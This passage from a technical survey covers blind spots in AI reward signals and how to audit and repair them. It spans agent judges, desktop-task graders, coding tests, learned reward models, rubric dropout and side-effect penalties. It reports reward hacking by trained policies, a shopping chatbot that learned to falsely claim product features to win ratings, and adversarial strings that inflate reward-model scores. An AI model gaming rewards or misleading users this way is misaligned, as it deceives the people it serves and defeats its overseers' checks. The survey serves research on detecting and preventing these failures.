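*AgentHorizon* (Lù, Vattikonda and colleagues, 2026) presents a benchmark with many more side effects. Annotators wrote pairs of similar instructions for desktop tasks, carried out both, and recorded the screen and their actions. Pairing a recording with the other instruction gives a run that looks finished but doesn't follow the instruction. In one such run, the annotator completes a project-management task and then posts an update to a company-wide Slack channel, which is the wrong place under the swapped instruction. Claude Opus 4.7 passed this run, but GPT-5.5 rejected it.

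The benchmark has 232 runs that achieve the goal but cause harm, risk or unwanted consequences. Abrich notes that the best judge on this category, GPT-5.5 working through the coding tool Codex, identified only 24.1% of them. A run counted as identified only if the judge rejected it and named the right type of error, so the judge may have rejected more than 24.1% of these runs.

The same judge was much better at rejecting bad runs than at identifying what was wrong with them. On the harder part of the benchmark, it rejected 90% of the 301 bad runs. Of those 301, 107 had side effects. Even if every bad run it passed was one of the 107, it must have rejected at least 77 of them, or 72%. For a reward based on the verdict, rejecting the run is enough. But the judge also rejected 28% of the valid runs in this part of the benchmark, so its high rejection rate was partly due to strictness toward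 good and bad runs alike.

In a control experiment, Lù and colleagues gave a smaller model, Qwen 3.6 27B, the recordings without any instruction, and it passed 98.9% of the correct runs and the same share of the swapped ones. These verdicts depend on the instruction because an action such as posting to the whole company is a mistake only if the user wanted something else. The mistakes in this benchmark are also unusually tidy, because people made the recordings on purpose. Agents that get stuck or click at random may cause different side effects.

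### Changes that no recording shows

Even a judge that examines every screenshot can lack the evidence it needs to decide. Wang, Lu and colleagues (2026) point out in *VeriCUA* that different application states can produce identical screenshots. For example, a screenshot may not show the contents of a saved file or a setting inside a closed menu.

The grader VeriCUA can use the application after the agent has finished. One model decides what to check and when to stop, and a second model carries out the checks. In one test, they had to verify that a presentation program's presenter console was off. When the first model gave the setting's location as well as the condition to check, the second model found the setting in two steps. When a different model replaced the first and gave only the condition, the second model took nine steps and never found the setting.

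On OSWorld, a benchmark of desktop tasks, VeriCUA agreed with the benchmark's verdicts 74.1% of the time without these checks and 82.0% with up to two rounds of them. This shows that the live application contains useful evidence that recordings lack. Higher agreement doesn't mean that VeriCUA catches side effects, because the programmatic verifiers that produce the benchmark's verdicts may miss them too. Wang and colleagues also trained VeriCUA to agree with such verdicts. If a verifier ignores an extra payment request, a model trained this way loses reward for objecting to it.

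The final state can also lack evidence of how the agent got there. *CUA-GYM* (Wang, Lu and colleagues, 2026) used AI agents to generate 32,112 training tasks, each with a program that computes the reward from the final state. One agent builds the starting state and a correct final state. Another writes the reward program without seeing the first agent's scripts, and the agents repeat the process until the program can tell the two states apart. A program that passes this test can still miss the damage when an agent being trained completes the task but breaks something else.

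Training on these tasks raised a model's score on a version of OSWorld from 54.5% to 62.1%. But the team acknowledges that the rewards can't distinguish a clean edit from a destructive series of actions that ends in the same state. For example, if an agent deleted a shared spreadsheet and then rebuilt it with the same contents, the run would pass a check of the cells. A more thorough check might detect that the edit history is gone, but not that a colleague needed the file while it was missing.

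A log of the agent's actions would show the deletion, but a model that reads the whole log might still miss it. In *BenchShield*, Zheng, Di and colleagues (2026) tested whether a model could detect reward hacking, though not side effects, from logs. They gave it the task description, log and final score for each of 40 runs, some honest and some not. It was right 36% of the time, worse than tossing a coin. By majority vote over three attempts, it missed 65% of the reward hacking and wrongly flagged 62.5% of the honest runs.

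Their own system also records what happens on the computer that hosts the evaluation, such as which files the grader read and where the score came from. It reached a verdict in seven-eighths of cases and was right in 96% of those. The two tests used different selections of runs, so the gap between 36% and 96% is only a rough measure of what the extra records add.

The AppWorld payment runs have a similar problem. The logs show a repeated call in 29 runs, but the database contained two identical new requests in only 6 of them. In the others, the second call may not have taken effect. A grader that read only the logs could therefore penalize agents for duplicates that never existed. Checking only the final database would avoid this, but it would miss anything an agent did and then undid.

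### Code that passes its tests

Tests for code usually check part of the frame condition, because a project's existing tests fail if a change breaks something they cover. But because tests only run the code, they don't measure whether it is readable, follows the project's style, or comes with good tests.

METR, an organization that evaluates AI systems, compared test results with manual review in its *Research Update* (2025). It gave agents 18 real tasks from two large open-source projects. Claude 3.7 Sonnet, a model from early 2025, passed the maintainers' tests 38% of the time (±19 points). METR then reviewed 15 of the model's changes by hand and found that none was ready to merge. The code often worked, but it had problems with test coverage, formatting or general quality.

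In a later study, METR (2026) looked at changes written by agents from mid-2024 to late 2025 that had passed the tests in SWE-bench Verified, a widely used coding benchmark. Maintainers would not have merged roughly half of these changes, even after METR adjusted for inconsistency in the maintainers' decisions. A reward based on those tests would have given the acceptable and unacceptable changes the same score.

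Many of the problems in the first study are omissions, such as missing tests, rather than unrequested changes. They have the same effect on training as the vase, because a reward based on the tests doesn't depend on good formatting, and one that also favours short runs would discourage writing extra tests. The results don't show that the agents couldn't do better, since they had only one attempt, whereas a human developer would normally revise the change after comments from a maintainer.

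## How to audit a reward for blind spots

Abrich found the uncounted payment request by planting it in a correct run and checking whether the tests still passed. An auditor can do much the same with any reward pipeline, even one that ends in a neural network with no readable rules, by comparing the scores of two runs that differ in one respect that matters to people. If the scores are equal, the pipeline has a blind spot.

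### The procedure

The first step is to list every stage between the event and the score, and write down what each stage discards. Each entry then suggests a pair of runs to compare and a way to confirm that they really differ. For the robot that puts a cup on a shelf, the list might begin like this:

| Stage | What it discards | Pair of runs | Independent check |
|---|---|---|---|
| Crop to the shelf | The rest of the room | Vase whole or smashed | A second camera |
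| One frame every five seconds | Brief events | Soft or hard bump against the shelf | A force sensor in the wrist |
| Encoder | Small local detail | Cup whole or chipped | A person inspects the cup |
| Rubric | Anything without a criterion | Shelf clean or scratched | Photographs before and after |

The auditor next makes the pairs. In a simulator, the auditor can copy the saved state of a run, break the vase, and render the images again. With a real robot, the auditor can replay the same motion, first with the vase intact and then with it broken. With text or software, the auditor edits the answer or the list of actions.

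It is hard to change only one attribute of an input. In *RATE* (Reber, Richardson and colleagues, 2024), a language model rewrote texts to change one attribute, such as turning a negative film review into a positive one. The model nearly always corrected typos too, so a higher score might have come from the spelling. The auditor therefore has the model turn the positive version negative again and compares the two rewrites, which both have clean spelling. This works if the unintended changes are alike in both directions and the reward adds their effect to that of the intended change. Auditors can take the same precaution with images by rendering both members of a pair with the same software, instead of comparing an edited picture with an original.

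Automatic checks can also remove bad edits. *DynaCF* (2026) discards an edited answer if it is empty, is identical to the original, or shares too few words with it. In some subjects, it also discards an edited answer if the numbers have changed. An edit that inserts "not" could pass all these checks and reverse the meaning, so someone still has to read a sample of the edits.

The auditor then confirms each difference through a channel that the reward doesn't use. Otherwise the auditor could mistake an edit that had no effect for a blind spot. For example, most of the repeated actions that passed AppWorld's tests left the database counters unchanged.

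The auditor should compare scores only after that. A language-model grader may score the same run differently each time, so the auditor should first measure this variation and ignore score differences that are no larger. If a harmful difference leaves the score unchanged, the auditor can bypass one filter at a time, for instance by giving the model the uncropped image, to find where the information was lost. The auditor should keep checking after finding one filter that removes the information, since another may remove it too.

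The last step is to count the same outcomes during training, through the same independent channel, in both successful and failed runs. The auditor should define each outcome in advance and check that the result doesn't depend on an arbitrary cutoff. Luo and colleagues, for instance, found the same rise in wrong-drawer runs with every cutoff from 5 to 40 mm. If a trusted reward exists, training a second policy on it helps to separate the effect of the audited reward from the effect of training in general.

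### Harmless changes need testing too

A reward could pass every test for harmful differences by dropping whenever anything changes. The audit therefore needs a second set of pairs, whose differences are harmless and should not change the score.

| | Score falls | Score stays the same |
|---|---|---|
| **Harmful difference** (the vase breaks) | Correct | Blind spot |
| **Harmless difference** (a shadow moves) | False alarm | Correct |

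A reward computed on the cropped shelf puts both of these pairs in the right-hand column. A reward that compares the whole room pixel by pixel puts both in the left-hand column. It catches every broken vase but also penalizes passing clouds, so a robot can't learn much about shelving cups from it. The rule against moving any unnamed object, which Luo and colleagues tried on the drawer task, failed in this way. An auditor should therefore report how often the reward misses harmful changes and how often it penalizes harmless ones. The auditor should also record any harmful change that raises the score, because training will push the agent toward it.

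A reward should sometimes respond to a "harmless" difference. People like longer answers to some extent, so a reward that favours length isn't necessarily wrong. *Flattery, Fluff, and Fog* (2025) used people's own choices as the standard and found that reward models had a skew of 60.1% towards longer answers, compared with 33.7% for people.

*Reward Under Attack* (Tiwari, Tomar and colleagues, 2026) applies the two-sided test to process reward models, which score each step of a mathematical solution. Harmless edits, which changed the wording or added padding, moved the scores of two models, Skywork and Qwen, by less than 0.1 in the vast majority of cases. Harmful edits had mixed effects. Pairing a solution with an unrelated question typically lowered Skywork's score by about 0.8 but hardly changed Qwen's. Inserting false assumptions into the reasoning lowered Qwen's score by a full point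 for some solutions and did not change it for many others.

They then trained a small language model on these rewards, using hard competition problems. Its reward rose above 0.9 while its accuracy stayed below 4%. The low accuracy may partly reflect the model's size, since a model with 1.5 billion parameters might fail at such problems under any reward. But about 43% of the gain in reward came from style, even though style had barely affected the scores in the earlier test. Training can push style much further than rewording an ordinary solution does, which is why the procedure goes beyond comparing pairs.

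### What sixty clean tests prove

Suppose an auditor makes 60 harmful edits and the score falls every time. If the reward misses a fraction p of such edits, the chance of seeing no misses is (1 − p)⁶⁰. For p = 5%, this is 0.95⁶⁰, or about 0.046. A reward that misses 5% or more would pass less than one time in twenty, so the auditor can say with 95% confidence that the miss rate is below about 5%.

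If n test edits produce no misses, the 95% upper bound on the miss rate is about 3/n, so a bound of 1% takes about 300 edits. A single miss among 60 edits raises the bound from about 5% to about 7.7%. The same arithmetic applies to false alarms on harmless edits.

The edits have to be independent. If the auditor breaks six objects in each of ten rooms, and the reward detects either all six or none depending on the room's lighting, the audit has only ten independent tests, and the bound is 26%. The result also covers only the kind of edit tested, so breaking vases provides no evidence about whether the reward detects scratched floors.

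Even with a 5% miss rate, more than 5% of a trained robot's accidents may go unpunished, because the bound applies to edits drawn at random, while training reinforces whatever scores well. If the missed accidents happen on the quickest route to the shelf, they may become the only accidents the robot has.

### Looking inside a learned reward

When a reward is a neural network, the auditor can also check which parts of its input affect the score. In *Understanding Learned Reward Functions*, Michaud, Gleave and Russell (2020) first made saliency maps, which highlight influential pixels. They did this either by calculating how much a tiny change in each pixel would change the score or by blurring patches of the image and measuring the effect. They then tested their guesses about what affected the score on hand-made images, called counterfactual inputs.

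In one experiment, an agent earned 1 for reaching a goal square on a small grid. A network learned this reward from images taken before and after each move. The correct rule needs both images, because the agent covers the goal when it arrives. But the saliency maps showed that only the second image had much influence, so Michaud and colleagues guessed that the network had learned the shortcut of outputting 0 if a goal is visible and 1 otherwise. They confirmed this with counterfactual inputs. The network gave a score near 1 when they deleted the goal, although the agent had reached nothing, and a score near 0 when the agent reached the original goal while an added second goal was still visible.

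In the video game Seaquest, the most influential region was the on-screen score. In Breakout it was the ball, because that game updates its on-screen score one step too late to help predict the reward.

A saliency map is useful for deciding what to test, but it is weak evidence by itself. In *Exploratory Not Explanatory*, Atrey, Clary and Jensen (2019) reviewed how researchers used these maps for game-playing agents and found that the researchers' explanations were often subjective and unfalsifiable. The map also covers only what reaches the network. If the crop has removed the vase, the map won't include the place where it stood.

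Even a confirmed flaw may not affect behaviour. Michaud and colleagues trained agents in a grid with two goals, and those trained on the faulty reward and the true one did almost equally well, even though the two rewards gave very different scores. The flaw would matter if the grid contained an object that deleted the goals, because the agent would then earn reward for reaching that object instead. *Explaining Learned Reward Functions with Counterfactual Trajectories* (2024) extends the approach from single inputs to whole runs.

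### Measuring the distance between two rewards

Another method compares two reward functions mathematically, without training a policy on either. Gleave, Dennis and colleagues (2020), in *Quantifying Differences in Reward Functions*, introduced a measure called EPIC, which ignores differences that don't change which policy is best. Doubling every reward is one such difference. Another is potential shaping, which assigns a number Φ(s) to every state s and adds γΦ(s′) − Φ(s) to the reward for moving from s to s′. EPIC removes any shaping from both rewards, calculates the correlation ρ between what remains over a chosen sample of steps, and converts it to a distance:

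distance = √((1 − ρ) / 2).

Equivalent rewards have a distance of 0, and exact opposites have a distance of 1.

Shaping can look like a penalty for breaking the vase. Let Φ be −1 when the vase is broken and 0 when it is whole, with γ = 0.99. The robot loses 0.99 when the vase breaks, then gains 0.01 at every later step. If the run never ends, the discounted gains exactly cancel the loss, so shaping leaves the best policy unchanged, and EPIC correctly gives a distance of 0. An auditor who compared scores only at the moment of impact would wrongly conclude that the reward protects the vase. Comparing totals over whole runs is safer.

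Real attempts end, however. If scoring stops after ten steps, the run with the broken vase scores 0.99¹⁰, or about 0.90, lower. The penalty then protects the vase, but EPIC still treats the two rewards as equivalent.

The choice of sample matters at least as much. If no step in the sample involves a broken vase, the reward for breaking one has no effect on the distance. Gleave and colleagues showed this with a reward called Mirage, which matched the true reward in a maze except at one remote spot, where it was higher than at the real goal. On steps from a randomly moving agent, Mirage's distance from the true reward was 0.017. A learned reward that produced good policies scored 0.036, so Mirage looked better, even though policies trained on it did very badly. When the sample also included runs by an expert, which got the agent around the maze's wall, Mirage's distance rose to 0.397.

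Gleave and colleagues prove that a small EPIC distance limits how much true reward a policy can lose, but only if the sample covers every step that the optimized policies would take. In *STARC*, Skalse, Motwani and colleagues (2023) show that EPIC gives no such limit under their definition of worst-case loss. Their own distances do, but calculating them requires knowing how the environment responds to actions. *Dynamics-Aware Comparison of Learned Reward Functions* (2022) points out that EPIC evaluates learned rewards on steps unlike any in their training data, where the values are inaccurate. According to *Reward Distance Comparisons Under Transition Sparsity* (2025), calculating EPIC exactly requires every possible step, which is feasible only in small environments.

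A simpler obstacle in most audits is that nobody has the true reward to compare with. Gleave and colleagues suggest comparing several learned rewards with one another, because a large cluster of similar rewards is more likely to be right. That reasoning fails when the rewards share a filter. If the same crop removes the vase from the images that ten reward models receive, all ten will ignore it, and comparing them won't reveal the omission.

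### Why a high accuracy figure is weak reassurance

Developers usually test a reward model on held-out data and report its accuracy or average error. Suppose a model scores 99% of the recorded runs correctly. In the other 1%, the robot holds the cup in mid-air, and the model gives these runs a 1 when they deserve a 0. The average error is 0.01, but a policy that always holds the cup in mid-air gets a perfect score and achieves nothing. Collecting more ordinary runs would lower the average error without making the reward safer.

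*The Perils of Optimizing Learned Reward Functions* (Fluri, Lang and colleagues, 2025) shows that low training error does not guarantee low regret, meaning the true reward lost by optimizing the learned reward instead of the true one. Skalse and colleagues point out that, for any reward R, a small enough ε makes εR and −εR as close numerically as one likes, but the two rewards still rank every pair of policies in opposite orders.

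A reward model can rank unseen comparisons accurately and still produce a policy that fails. Tien, He and colleagues (2022), in *Causal Confusion and Reward Misidentification in Preference-Based Reward Learning*, trained reward models on comparisons between runs of simulated robots. In a task where an arm had to reach a target, the model ranked 96.6% of unseen pairs correctly, but the policy trained on it reached the target in only 10% of attempts, compared with 82.7% for a policy trained on the true reward. The failing policy had learned to fold the arm and spin. The learned reward scored it much higher than the successful policy, so the optimizer hadn't failed.

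This is a case of causal confusion, in which a model relies on something that merely accompanies good behaviour. Faster movement was slightly correlated with high reward in the training data, so spinning very fast earned a high reward. Removing irrelevant inputs such as joint speed greatly improved the results, which supports masking and cropping.

But removing a relevant input sharply reduced success in another task, where a robot had to feed a person with a spoon. When the reward model received all the relevant information, the trained policy succeeded in 97.3% of attempts. Without information about the food, it succeeded in only 4.0%, because it brought the spoon to the person's mouth but spilled the food on the way. A policy trained on the true reward with the same restricted view succeeded in 99.0% of attempts, so the missing input caused the failures through its effect on the learned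 reward.

Tien and colleagues also found that EPIC can have the same weakness as test accuracy. When EPIC was computed on samples from the training data, rewards learned from noisy comparisons looked closer to the true reward than rewards learned from clean comparisons, but they looked further away when the samples came from the trained policy's runs.

Language models provide similar evidence. *RewardBench 2* (2025) compares eight strong reward models whose benchmark scores range from 55.5 to 68.5. Policies trained on them by reinforcement learning scored between 59.5 and 60.7, and the best policy was trained on the reward model with the lowest benchmark score. The policies' scores are so close that their order may be noise, but a 13-point gap between reward models clearly made little difference to the policies. One possible reason, given in *What Makes a Reward Model a Good Teacher?* (2025),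 is that a policy can learn much more slowly from a more accurate reward model if that model gives the policy's initial outputs nearly equal scores.

More targeted measures of a reward model better predict the results of training. *Reward Models are Metrics in a Trench Coat* (2025) reports evidence that a reward model's worst results predict the trained policy's quality better than its average results. In Luo and colleagues' smaller drawer experiments with Robometer, the increase in wrong-drawer runs after training correlated strongly with how far those runs scored above the average of all runs (0.80), but only weakly with the reward model's ability to rank successes above them (0.10).

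### Differences nobody thought of

The main objection to such an audit is that it can test only for differences someone has already thought of, and new ones keep turning up. *One Bias After Another* (2026) tested five recent reward models for known problems, such as a preference for longer answers, and found two new ones, sensitivity to an answer's position and to the writing style of particular language models.

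Software can propose candidates. *BiasScope* (2026) searches automatically for biases in language-model judges. In *RewardExplainer*, He, Wu and colleagues (2026) train a language model to compare two answers with different scores and suggest, in its own words, what caused the difference. They then add the suggested feature to the lower-scoring answer and remove it from the higher-scoring one. The explanation has support if the lower score rises and the higher score falls. Even the best version's explanations passed both checks less than half the time, so the checks are essential.

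Direct optimization also doesn't require the auditor to list possible blind spots in advance. Tiwari and colleagues searched for 100-token strings that would raise the scores of flawed solutions, and increased the smallest Skywork model's average score from 0.24 to 0.95. The same kind of search lowered Qwen's score, but policies trained on Qwen's reward still exploited it by writing very little and so avoiding errors.

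These methods are limited because they all start from differences in score or look for ways to raise it, and a simple blind spot leaves the score unchanged. For example, smashing a vase outside the crop doesn't affect the score, so an explainer has no difference to analyze and an optimizer can't use it to get a higher score. To find this kind of blind spot, the auditor has to compare runs with equal scores and look for other differences between them.

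One way to find blind spots is to compare the whole recorded state before and after each run. A simulator can list every object that moved, and a database can list every row that changed, whether or not anyone suspected a problem. Most of these changes will be normal, such as a robot arm's new pose, and someone has to sort through them. The recorded state also has gaps. For example, a simulator that stores only a vase's position and angle can't record a crack in it.

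Another way to audit a reward is to have people watch complete runs without a checklist and describe anything they wouldn't have wanted. For example, METR's manual reviews caught problems in code that the automatic tests had missed. Reviewers need more evidence than the reward uses, or they will miss the same things.

The best runs to review are the policy's own. In one of the drawer experiments, most of the runs that Robometer scored highest had opened the wrong drawer, and anyone who watched them would have noticed the problem without already suspecting it. High-scoring runs are good for finding exploits, but a random sample is better for finding damage that doesn't affect the score. By the earlier arithmetic, if an accident happens in 5% of runs, a random sample of 60 has about a 95% chance of including at least one. The sampling has to be repeated as training continues. Under Robometer,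 wrong-drawer runs became more common the further the policy moved from its starting behaviour, so a review of the first policy alone would have underestimated them.

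## How to train when the reward has blind spots

An audit may show that a reward ignores the vase because of the crop, the reward model or the rubric, and each cause needs a different fix. Researchers have tried changing the evidence, the scorer, the criteria and the training objective. They have also designed agents that act cautiously when they know evidence is missing.

### Collecting more evidence

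The most direct repair is to give the grader more evidence, such as another camera view or a count of new database rows. VeriCUA, a grader from Wang and colleagues, can open files and menus after a desktop agent has finished. They trained a small agent on 206 tasks and tested it on those tasks plus 74 new ones that involved several applications. Before training, the agent solved 123 of the 280 tasks at least once in four attempts. After training on VeriCUA's verdicts, it solved 132, compared with 128 for an agent trained on verdicts from an untrained version of the same grader.

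These gains are small, perhaps because VeriCUA rarely collected the extra evidence. While the agent trained, it used the live application for only about 4% of its verdicts and based the rest on recorded screenshots. This is partly by design. Each live check takes computing time, so VeriCUA's own training gives a higher reward for a correct verdict reached without one. Checking can also change the application's state, so Wang and colleagues record the correct outcome before any checks begin.

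Sometimes the evidence doesn't exist yet when the evaluator gives its score. *RLHS* (Liang, Hu and colleagues, 2025) studies a shopping chatbot that knows each product's features, while the shopper knows only what the chatbot reveals. A shopper who needs a television with 8K resolution may rate the chatbot highly after it falsely claims that a television has it. With hindsight simulation, a language model first simulates the purchase and its outcome, and the evaluator rates the chatbot only after learning that outcome.

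The simulator must predict the outcome without access to the chatbot's claims. The chatbot can then raise a shopper's expectations but can't change the predicted outcome. The simulator may be wrong about some products, but the chatbot can't gain by misleading it.

Liang and colleagues tested two trained chatbots on 200 people. Right after the conversation, people rated the ordinary chatbot 3.74 out of 5 and the one trained with hindsight 3.69. After buyers learned whether the product met their needs, the ratings were 2.65 and 3.71. The regret rate, based on whether buyers wanted to return the product, was 64% for the ordinary chatbot and 23% for the one trained with hindsight.

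People who bought nothing received no new information, so their second rating couldn't reflect whether the chatbot had talked them out of a suitable product. More generally, a simulation shows only the consequences its designers included. If it ends once the cup is on the shelf, it won't show that someone later came looking for the vase.

### Teaching the scorer about failure

When a policy finds a pose that fools a success classifier, an engineer can add pictures of that pose to the classifier's training data, labeled as failures. VICE, the method introduced in *Variational Inverse Control with Events* (Fu, Singh and colleagues, 2018), automates this. The classifier trains with the user's examples of the desired outcome as positives and the states the current policy reaches as negatives, and it keeps training as the policy changes. If the robot learns to hold the cup in mid-air, pictures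 of that pose become negatives and their score falls.

VICE also labels the robot's real successes as negatives. If a picture appears equally often with both labels, the best possible classifier scores it 0.5. For the same reason, more VICE training can't separate a held cup from a shelved cup if the two look identical after cropping.

The original method was also limited to learning from runs of the current policy, and each success example had to include an action as well as a state, which is awkward for a user to provide. *End-to-End Robotic Reinforcement Learning without Reward Engineering* (2019) removed both limits and added queries in which a person labels some states. SERL, a 2024 software package for training real robots, includes VICE as one way to obtain a reward.

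Engineers can also choose which failures to train the classifier on. A hard negative is a failure that closely resembles a success, such as opening the wrong drawer. A classifier learns little about this case from ordinary failures, because it can reject most of them by detecting that nothing moved. Hard negatives are labeled correctly, unlike VICE's automatic negatives, but someone has to think of the failure or wait for the policy to produce it.

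A cheaper option leaves the model alone and changes its instructions. Gumbsch, Barcellona and colleagues (2026), in *From Demonstrations to Rewards*, start with a few successful demonstrations in which a person has marked when the task is complete. They cut each recording at every frame, which gives many clips of unfinished attempts and a few of finished ones. A vision-language model then rewrites the task instruction for the reward model, and each rewrite replaces the old version only if it improves this objective:

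true negative rate + 0.01 × true positive rate.

Because the weight is small, false positives affect the score far more than missed successes do. Raising the share of correctly rejected clips by one percentage point adds as much to the score as going from recognizing no successes to recognizing all of them. An instruction that always led to the answer "no" would score 1.00 out of a possible 1.01, so Gumbsch and colleagues run the search several times to avoid settling on such an instruction.

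For a task in which a robot picks up a can and puts it in its place, rewriting the instruction cut the false positive rate on the demonstration clips from 26.1% to zero, but it also cut the true positive rate from 100% to 68.8%. Policies trained with the rewritten instructions did better in simulation, by up to 40% on some tasks. When a real robot had to put a lid on a pot, its success rate after about 100 attempts was 20% higher than with the original instruction.

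Some rewritten instructions are odd. One calls a blue stick red, apparently because this suits the model's faulty perception of the scene. Gumbsch and colleagues warn that the method could overfit if the view changes after the demonstrations.

A bigger limitation for side effects is that the data contains only one kind of failure. Every negative clip comes from the early part of a good run, so the search can help the model recognize unfinished tasks, but it has no examples of runs that open the wrong drawer or break a vase. Some rewritten instructions also tell the model to ignore slight rotation or misalignment. That is reasonable for a mug under a coffee machine, but it deliberately adds a blind spot to the reward.

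### Repairing a rubric

*Rubric Dropout* (Yang, Guo and colleagues, 2026) proposes a fix that takes one line of code. It drops a random subset of the criteria, usually 30% to 50%, from the reward at each training step. All answers to the same question are scored on the same remaining criteria, so their scores stay comparable. The policy can then no longer rely on a trick that satisfies one criterion, such as opening every answer with a bulleted summary to count as "well-organized".

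Near-duplicate criteria weaken this effect. If three criteria cover the same requirement and each independently has a 50% chance of being left out, all three are left out together only 12.5% of the time. A variant called Block Dropout groups similar criteria and leaves them out together, which raises that chance to 50%.

Yang and colleagues trained models with a weak grader and used a stronger one to measure quality on separate benchmarks. Over the last third of training, dropping about half the criteria raised the average score of an 8-billion-parameter model from 28.2 to 30.1 in medicine and from 50.4 to 57.4 in science. In science, the model's score still fell 16.4 points from its peak, compared with 21.5 points when all the criteria were used.

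Stopping training early would have helped more than dropout. Without dropout, the science model peaked at 67.5, ten points above the late average with dropout. But finding that peak requires regular checks with the stronger grader, which costs about twenty times as much per token. Dropout helps an engineer who doesn't know when to stop training. It can't add a criterion missing from the list, because every random subset is drawn from that list.

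Xia and colleagues tested dimension balancing, which gives a rubric's thinly covered dimensions as much weight as the others. The table compares its late-training scores with those of the ordinary rubric sum and Rubric Dropout at a 50% rate.

| Benchmark | Rubric sum | Rubric Dropout | Dimension balancing |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chat | 67.4 | 69.5 | 72.5 |
| Science research questions | 79.6 | 81.4 | 83.2 |
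| Science exam questions | 40.7 | 45.0 | 49.7 |
| Medicine | 53.8 | 55.3 | 55.7 |

Balancing had little advantage over dropout in medicine, where the rubrics already spread their weight more evenly.

For qualities that no criterion covers, Xia and colleagues propose a second method, called completion. They take the score from a general preference model, subtract the part that a linear regression on the rubric dimensions can predict, and treat the remainder as an extra dimension. They report better chat answers than with the rubric alone, the preference score alone, or a simple combination of the two. The remainder can reward a quality that nobody wrote down, but it also contains any bias of the preference model that the rubric doesn't predict, such as favoring flattery.

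*Scoring Higher, Answering Worse* regroups rubric criteria into two to five dimensions that follow the stages of a medical consultation. An answer earns credit for a dimension only if it meets every criterion in it, which greatly reduces the value of isolated easy points. Suppose a dimension has five criteria, and an answer is certain to meet one of them. If it has an independent 50% chance of meeting each of the other four, it earns credit only 0.5⁴, or about 6%, of the time. If each chance is 90%, it earns credit about 66% of the time.

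Each dimension also has a failure clause that cancels its credit if the answer does something harmful, such as delaying urgent care. Recommending a needless high-risk test barely changed the ordinary reward, but it lowers the new reward by 5.8 points.

This repair recovered a little over a third of a 4-billion-parameter model's loss on the physicians' criteria, raising its score to 36.8. A model twice as large scored 45.8, compared with 29.5 after ordinary rubric training. Answers remained long because the reward still adds up the dimensions. They averaged 9,800 characters, compared with 3,000 before training.

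In medicine, having the grader read the original checklist and give one overall score worked about as well as the new rubrics, with the smaller model reaching 36.7. Engineers may want to try this much simpler change before reorganizing thousands of rubrics. The new rubrics also did slightly worse than the old ones on a science benchmark that rewards breadth, where adding material often helps.

### Penalties for closing off options

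All of these repairs need a person or a model to recognize what is valuable. Another line of research tries to discourage side effects without a list of valuable things. It relies on the fact that breaking a vase makes some future tasks impossible, even if no one knows yet what those tasks will be.

Krakovna, Orseau and colleagues (2020), in *Avoiding Side Effects By Considering Future Tasks*, add a bonus for still being able to do other tasks later. Each future task i is to reach some state of the world, and nᵢ(s) is the number of steps this would take from the current state s. In a deterministic world, the bonus is

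bonus(s) = β · D · Σ F(i) · γ^nᵢ(s),

where F(i) is the probability of task i and β sets the importance of future tasks. (This β is unrelated to the strength of a KL penalty.) An impossible task contributes zero. D is 1 at the end of the run and 1 − γ at every earlier step, which spreads the bonus over the run.

In the example of the vase in the straight line between the arm and the shelf, suppose there are twenty equally likely future tasks. Two of them need an intact vase, and each of those two contributes 0.9 while it is possible. Breaking the vase then lowers the average by 2/20 × 0.9 = 0.09. If the vase breaks at step five, the robot loses about 0.086β over the whole run. Going through the vase earns 0.036 more from the task than going around it, so the robot goes around if β is above about 0.42, without having been told that vases are valuable.

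Krakovna and colleagues use the largest β that still lets the agent complete its task. An older kind of bonus rewards only the ability to return to the starting state, which fails when the task requires an irreversible action. A robot making an omelette has to break eggs, so it loses that bonus anyway, and the bonus then gives it no reason to avoid setting the kitchen on fire.

### Someone else's sandwich

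The bonus has a serious flaw when the robot isn't the only cause of change in its environment. Suppose a person is about to eat a sandwich. The robot has two equally likely future tasks, each worth 0.9 while it is possible, and one of them needs the sandwich. Eating the sandwich lowers the average from 0.9 to 0.45, and the robot can prevent this by taking the sandwich away.

To avoid this, the method needs a baseline, which describes what would have happened by default. Relative reachability, from *Penalizing side effects using stepwise relative reachability* (2018), penalizes an agent for making states harder to reach than they would be under the baseline. For each state, the penalty in a deterministic world is

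max(0, γ^n′ − γ^n),

where n is the distance from the agent's current state and n′ is the distance from the baseline state. The method then averages this over all states.

A poor baseline brings the sandwich problem back. If the baseline is the starting state, the sandwich still exists there, so the robot receives a penalty of 0.45 when the person eats the sandwich and none when the robot takes it away. If the baseline is a run in which the robot does nothing, the person eats the sandwich in that run too, so the robot receives no penalty for leaving the person alone.

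Krakovna and colleagues build such a baseline into their bonus by giving credit for a future task only to the extent that it would also have been possible by default. They tested the methods in small grid worlds. In one, the agent could take a sushi dish off a conveyor belt before a person ate it. In the others, the quickest route broke a vase or pushed boxes into places from which the agent couldn't retrieve them. The table shows the average number of unwanted events per run.

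| Extra reward | Sushi taken | Vase broken | Box stuck | Boxes stuck, two-box puzzle |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0 | 1 | 1 | 2 |
| Ability to return to the start | 0 | 0 | 1 | 2 |
| Future tasks, no baseline | 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Future tasks, with baseline | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Future tasks, with baseline, estimated by a network | 0.05 | 0.12 | 0.22 | 0.53 |

The last row matters most for real use, because exact calculation ran out of memory on a puzzle with only three boxes.

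The baseline also has to start at the right time. In another example from Krakovna and colleagues, an agent opens the front door to go to the store, and the wind will knock over a vase unless the agent closes the door behind it. Some methods restart the baseline at every step. Once the door is open, the vase would break by default, so the agent has no reason to close the door. A baseline that runs from the beginning avoids this, since the agent would never have opened the door. "Doing nothing" can still be hard to define, for instance for a car on a motorway. Krakovna and colleagues leave the choice of baseline to later work.

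Attainable utility preservation, introduced in *Conservative Agency via Attainable Utility Preservation* (2019), replaces reachable states with a set of auxiliary rewards. In one common form, the agent maximizes

R(s, a) − λ · Σ |Qᵢ(s, a) − Qᵢ(s, a₀)| / Σ Qᵢ(s, a₀),

where R is the task reward, a₀ is a baseline action such as doing nothing, and Qᵢ(s, a) is the most that the agent could still earn under auxiliary reward i after taking action a. According to *On Avoiding Power-Seeking by Artificial Intelligence* (2022), the method produces careful and effective behaviour even with randomly generated auxiliary rewards.

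Taking the absolute value penalizes the agent for gaining abilities as well as for losing them. In the sandwich example, relative reachability does not penalize the robot for taking the sandwich away, so only the wasted time discourages it. A penalty on absolute changes discourages it further, because taking the sandwich preserves an option that would otherwise have disappeared.

Choosing λ is difficult because a low value permits damage and a high one stops the agent from working. *Calibrating Conservatism for Scalable Oversight* (2026) adjusts λ while the agent operates and guarantees a limit on the long-run rate of undesirable outcomes. The adjustment depends on detecting those outcomes, so undetected breakage can't raise λ.

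### Do these penalties avoid the blind spot?

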